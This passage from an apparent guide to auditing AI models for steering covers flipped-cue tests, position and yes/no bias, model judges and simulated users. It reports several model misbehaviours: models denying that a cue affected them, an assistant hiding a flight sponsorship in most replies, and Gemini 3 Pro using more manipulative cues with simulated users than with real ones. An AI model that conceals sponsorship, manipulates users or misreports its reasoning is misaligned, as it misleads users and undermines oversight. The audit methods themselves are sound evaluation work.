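A *flipped-cue test* gives a model the same choice with no cue, with a cue for one option and with the same cue for the other. For instance, "our most popular plan" could appear on neither insurer's page, on Alder's or on Birch's. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, using choices such as which group of people to save. The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 points on average across three sets of questions. Repeating the test without a cue changed the results by only 1 to 2.5 points, so the shifts were not random variation.

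A model that splits its choices evenly without a cue may still be easier to push one way than the other. This was true in about 40% of the evenly split cases on two sets of questions and 9% on the third. Some cues also backfired, with 18% and 11% of the significant effects on the same two sets going against the cue. You could therefore learn little about the effect of a cue for Birch by testing only a cue for Alder. Asking the model doesn't help, because in 78% of the backfires it recognised the cue but answered that it had made no difference.

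A *crossed design* separates features that normally occur together. If a prompt always calls the first plan "A" and the second "B", a model that favours the first plan could be responding to its position or its letter. Suppose the tester varies them separately and the model picks Birch this often:

| | Birch labelled A | Birch labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Birch first | 90% | 80% |
| Birch second | 40% | 30% |

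Position accounts for a difference of 50 points (85% against 35%) and the label for 10 (65% against 55%). Averaging all four cells gives Birch 60%, an estimate of how much the model favours the plan itself. The usual prompt would produce only the 90% and 30% results, and there would be no way to tell how much of the 60-point gap came from position and how much from the label.

*When the Judge Acts* (2026) describes a Qwen model choosing among images labelled with letters. When the researchers replaced the letters with codes unrelated to order, the model still picked the first image in 51.8% of trials, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even spread. Removing the letters from a list of plans may therefore do little to reduce position bias.

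Yes-or-no questions are harder to test because a "yes" is a word, a position in the list of answers and an endorsement of the proposal. A simple audit asks both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" and checks that the answers don't contradict each other, but it doesn't separate these three effects. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them in 1.35 million trials with ten models. On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values indicate a bias against "yes", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias on the simple audit, at −0.08. But when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it favoured endorsing the proposal by 0.42, the largest such preference of any model tested.

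The simple audit would have wrongly passed Luna. A tester who asks only "Is Birch right for me?" and "Is Birch wrong for me?" could make the same mistake, so it is better to ask the model which plan it recommends.

### How a share of one half can hide a bias

Testing both orders and averaging the results doesn't by itself reveal position bias. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 users' descriptions, each once with Birch listed first and once with Alder listed first. Three very different models could all choose Birch half the time.

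| What the model does | Birch both times | Alder both times | First plan both times | Second plan both times | Birch's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first plan | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Matches the plan to the user's needs | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Picks at random | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The tester has to keep each pair of answers together and sort the pairs as in the table. If "first plan both times" and "second plan both times" occur at different rates, that is a sign of position bias. If they are about equally common, the model may just be inconsistent.

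Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, sorted choices this way when re-analysing an experiment in which models chose between human and AI-written descriptions. Across 27 runs, the choice followed the order on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B preferred AI-written product descriptions to human ones 63% of the time when it had written them itself, and 83% of the time when another model had. Most of this gap came from the order, though it looked like a dislike of its own writing. The model's choice followed the order for 72% of its own descriptions and only 26% of the others, which pulled the 63% figure towards one half. Among the items on which it chose the same text in both orders, its preference for AI-written descriptions differed by only 2 points between the two groups.

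A single score for position bias can mislead in a similar way. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that one common score multiplies how often order changes an answer by how strongly those changes favour particular positions. For example, a model that picks the first-listed plan in both orders for 30 users and the second-listed plan in both orders for 10 has a net lean of 20 towards the first position. A model that picks the first-listed plan in both orders for 20 users, and never picks the second-listed plan in both, has the same net lean. Order changes the recommendation for 40 users with one model and 20 with the other, so a tester should report both factors.

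Repeating one prompt thousands of times doesn't make up for testing too few situations. In Żatuchin's data, results for some types of item varied several times more than chance alone would explain. Increasing the trials per combination of models from 200 to 3,000 would have raised the power to detect a 5-point effect from 66% to 85%, about the same gain as using eight models instead of five. An operator testing one assistant would probably learn more from 50 sets of plans with 20 runs each than from one set with 1,000 runs.

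### Using a model as the judge

Operators often use another model to judge these answers, which works best when the question is simple. In the flight study by Maier and colleagues, three models judged the same 1,000 replies. Agreement between each pair of judges (kappa) was at least 0.78 on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight, but ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 on whether it concealed the sponsorship. One judge found concealment in 5% of replies, while the other two found it in 33% and 34%.

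The two judges with nearly equal rates had a kappa of 0.56, which implies that they still disagreed on about one reply in five. A tester who compared only their totals would have missed this disagreement.

A judge should see only what the user sees. In an early run, the judge was given the assistant's hidden reasoning along with its reply. The reasoning contained the words "Sponsoring Partners", copied from the system prompt, so the judge classified the sponsorship as disclosed. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

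An operator can make the judge's job easier by asking it to record a decision instead of rating fairness. When Huang had models state their decisions in their own words, judges from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the labels they both assigned. On a similar task, the flight judges agreed on what the assistant had recommended in only 69% to 89% of replies. The judge therefore needs a "no clear recommendation" option, and a person should check a sample of its labels from each version of the answer, because extra mistakes on one version will look like steering.

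### Using models in place of users

A more tempting shortcut is to replace the participants with models that play users, which would remove most of the cost. The tester describes an imaginary user to the model, shows it the answer and records its choice. This relies on the model ignoring whatever the tester has described as unimportant to that user.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* tested that assumption. In one example, the researchers changed a simulated user from liking risk to avoiding it, then asked which of two phone cases the user would take, identical except that one was bright orange and the other grey. They measured how far the change in attitude shifted the choice of colour, separately for each order of the options so that opposite shifts could not cancel out. For two options, the shift is the difference in the probability of choosing one of them. If the risk-taker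 picks orange 70% of the time and the cautious user 50%, the shift is 0.20.

When the description said that the user had no colour preference, the shift exceeded 0.15 in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 test cases, depending on which of five models played the user. When the description gave a definite preference, at most 3.6% of cases did. The models could follow a stated preference but could not act as a user without one would. They correctly reported that the user had no preference even while colour affected their choices, so asking the simulated user does not reveal the problem.

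This is a serious problem for testing neutrality, because the users most easily swayed by presentation are often those without a strong preference. It can also distort the measured effect of other factors. In simulated investment decisions, adding irrelevant colour labels to brochures changed the estimated effect of a user's attitude to risk by 25.5 points. A simulated test of health plans might similarly seem to show that a warm description sways cautious users, when the model has only associated caution with certain words.

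Simulated users can also change how the assistant behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real ones. Simulations are still useful for finding broken links, missing facts or confusing questions before a test with people, but they can't replace that test.

### Deciding whether an answer passes

Before collecting any data, the operator should set the largest steering effect it will tolerate. For a health plan this might be 5 percentage points, which is still 5,000 of every 100,000 customers. The result then falls into one of three groups.

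- The answer passes if the whole 95% interval lies between −5 and 5 points.
- It fails if the estimate is beyond 5 points in either direction and the interval excludes zero.
- Any other result is undecided, and the operator needs more people.

The 11-point effect at the start of this section fails. An effect of 2 points with an interval from −8 to 12 is undecided, although many reports would call it "no significant difference". Under this rule, testing an answer that has no steering effect takes about 2,100 people per version for an 80% chance of passing, or about 530 with a tolerance of 10 points. Few operators can afford to test every answer this way, so they should start with the comparisons that affect the most people or the most money.

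A steering effect is a net figure, so opposite effects in two groups can cancel out. The operator should name a few important groups in advance, recruit enough people in each, and apply the rule to each group separately.

When an answer fails, the operator should first repair any instruction that favours an option, because it can affect every channel at once. They should then correct missing or mismatched facts, which can mislead even a careful reader. After that, they should work on the channel with the largest effect, for instance by removing a closing line that offers to start only the Birch application.

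Order needs a separate fix, because shuffling the plans only spreads the advantage of being listed first among them, and the answer will fail the same test again. The operator can try to reduce the effect with a shorter answer or a table. If the effect remains, the operator should sort the plans by the user's own criterion.

The operator should then repeat the test with new people, because evening out the wording can make the plans look more alike, which may strengthen the effect of order. Also, if the operator tried several repairs and kept the one that scored best, part of its score was probably luck.
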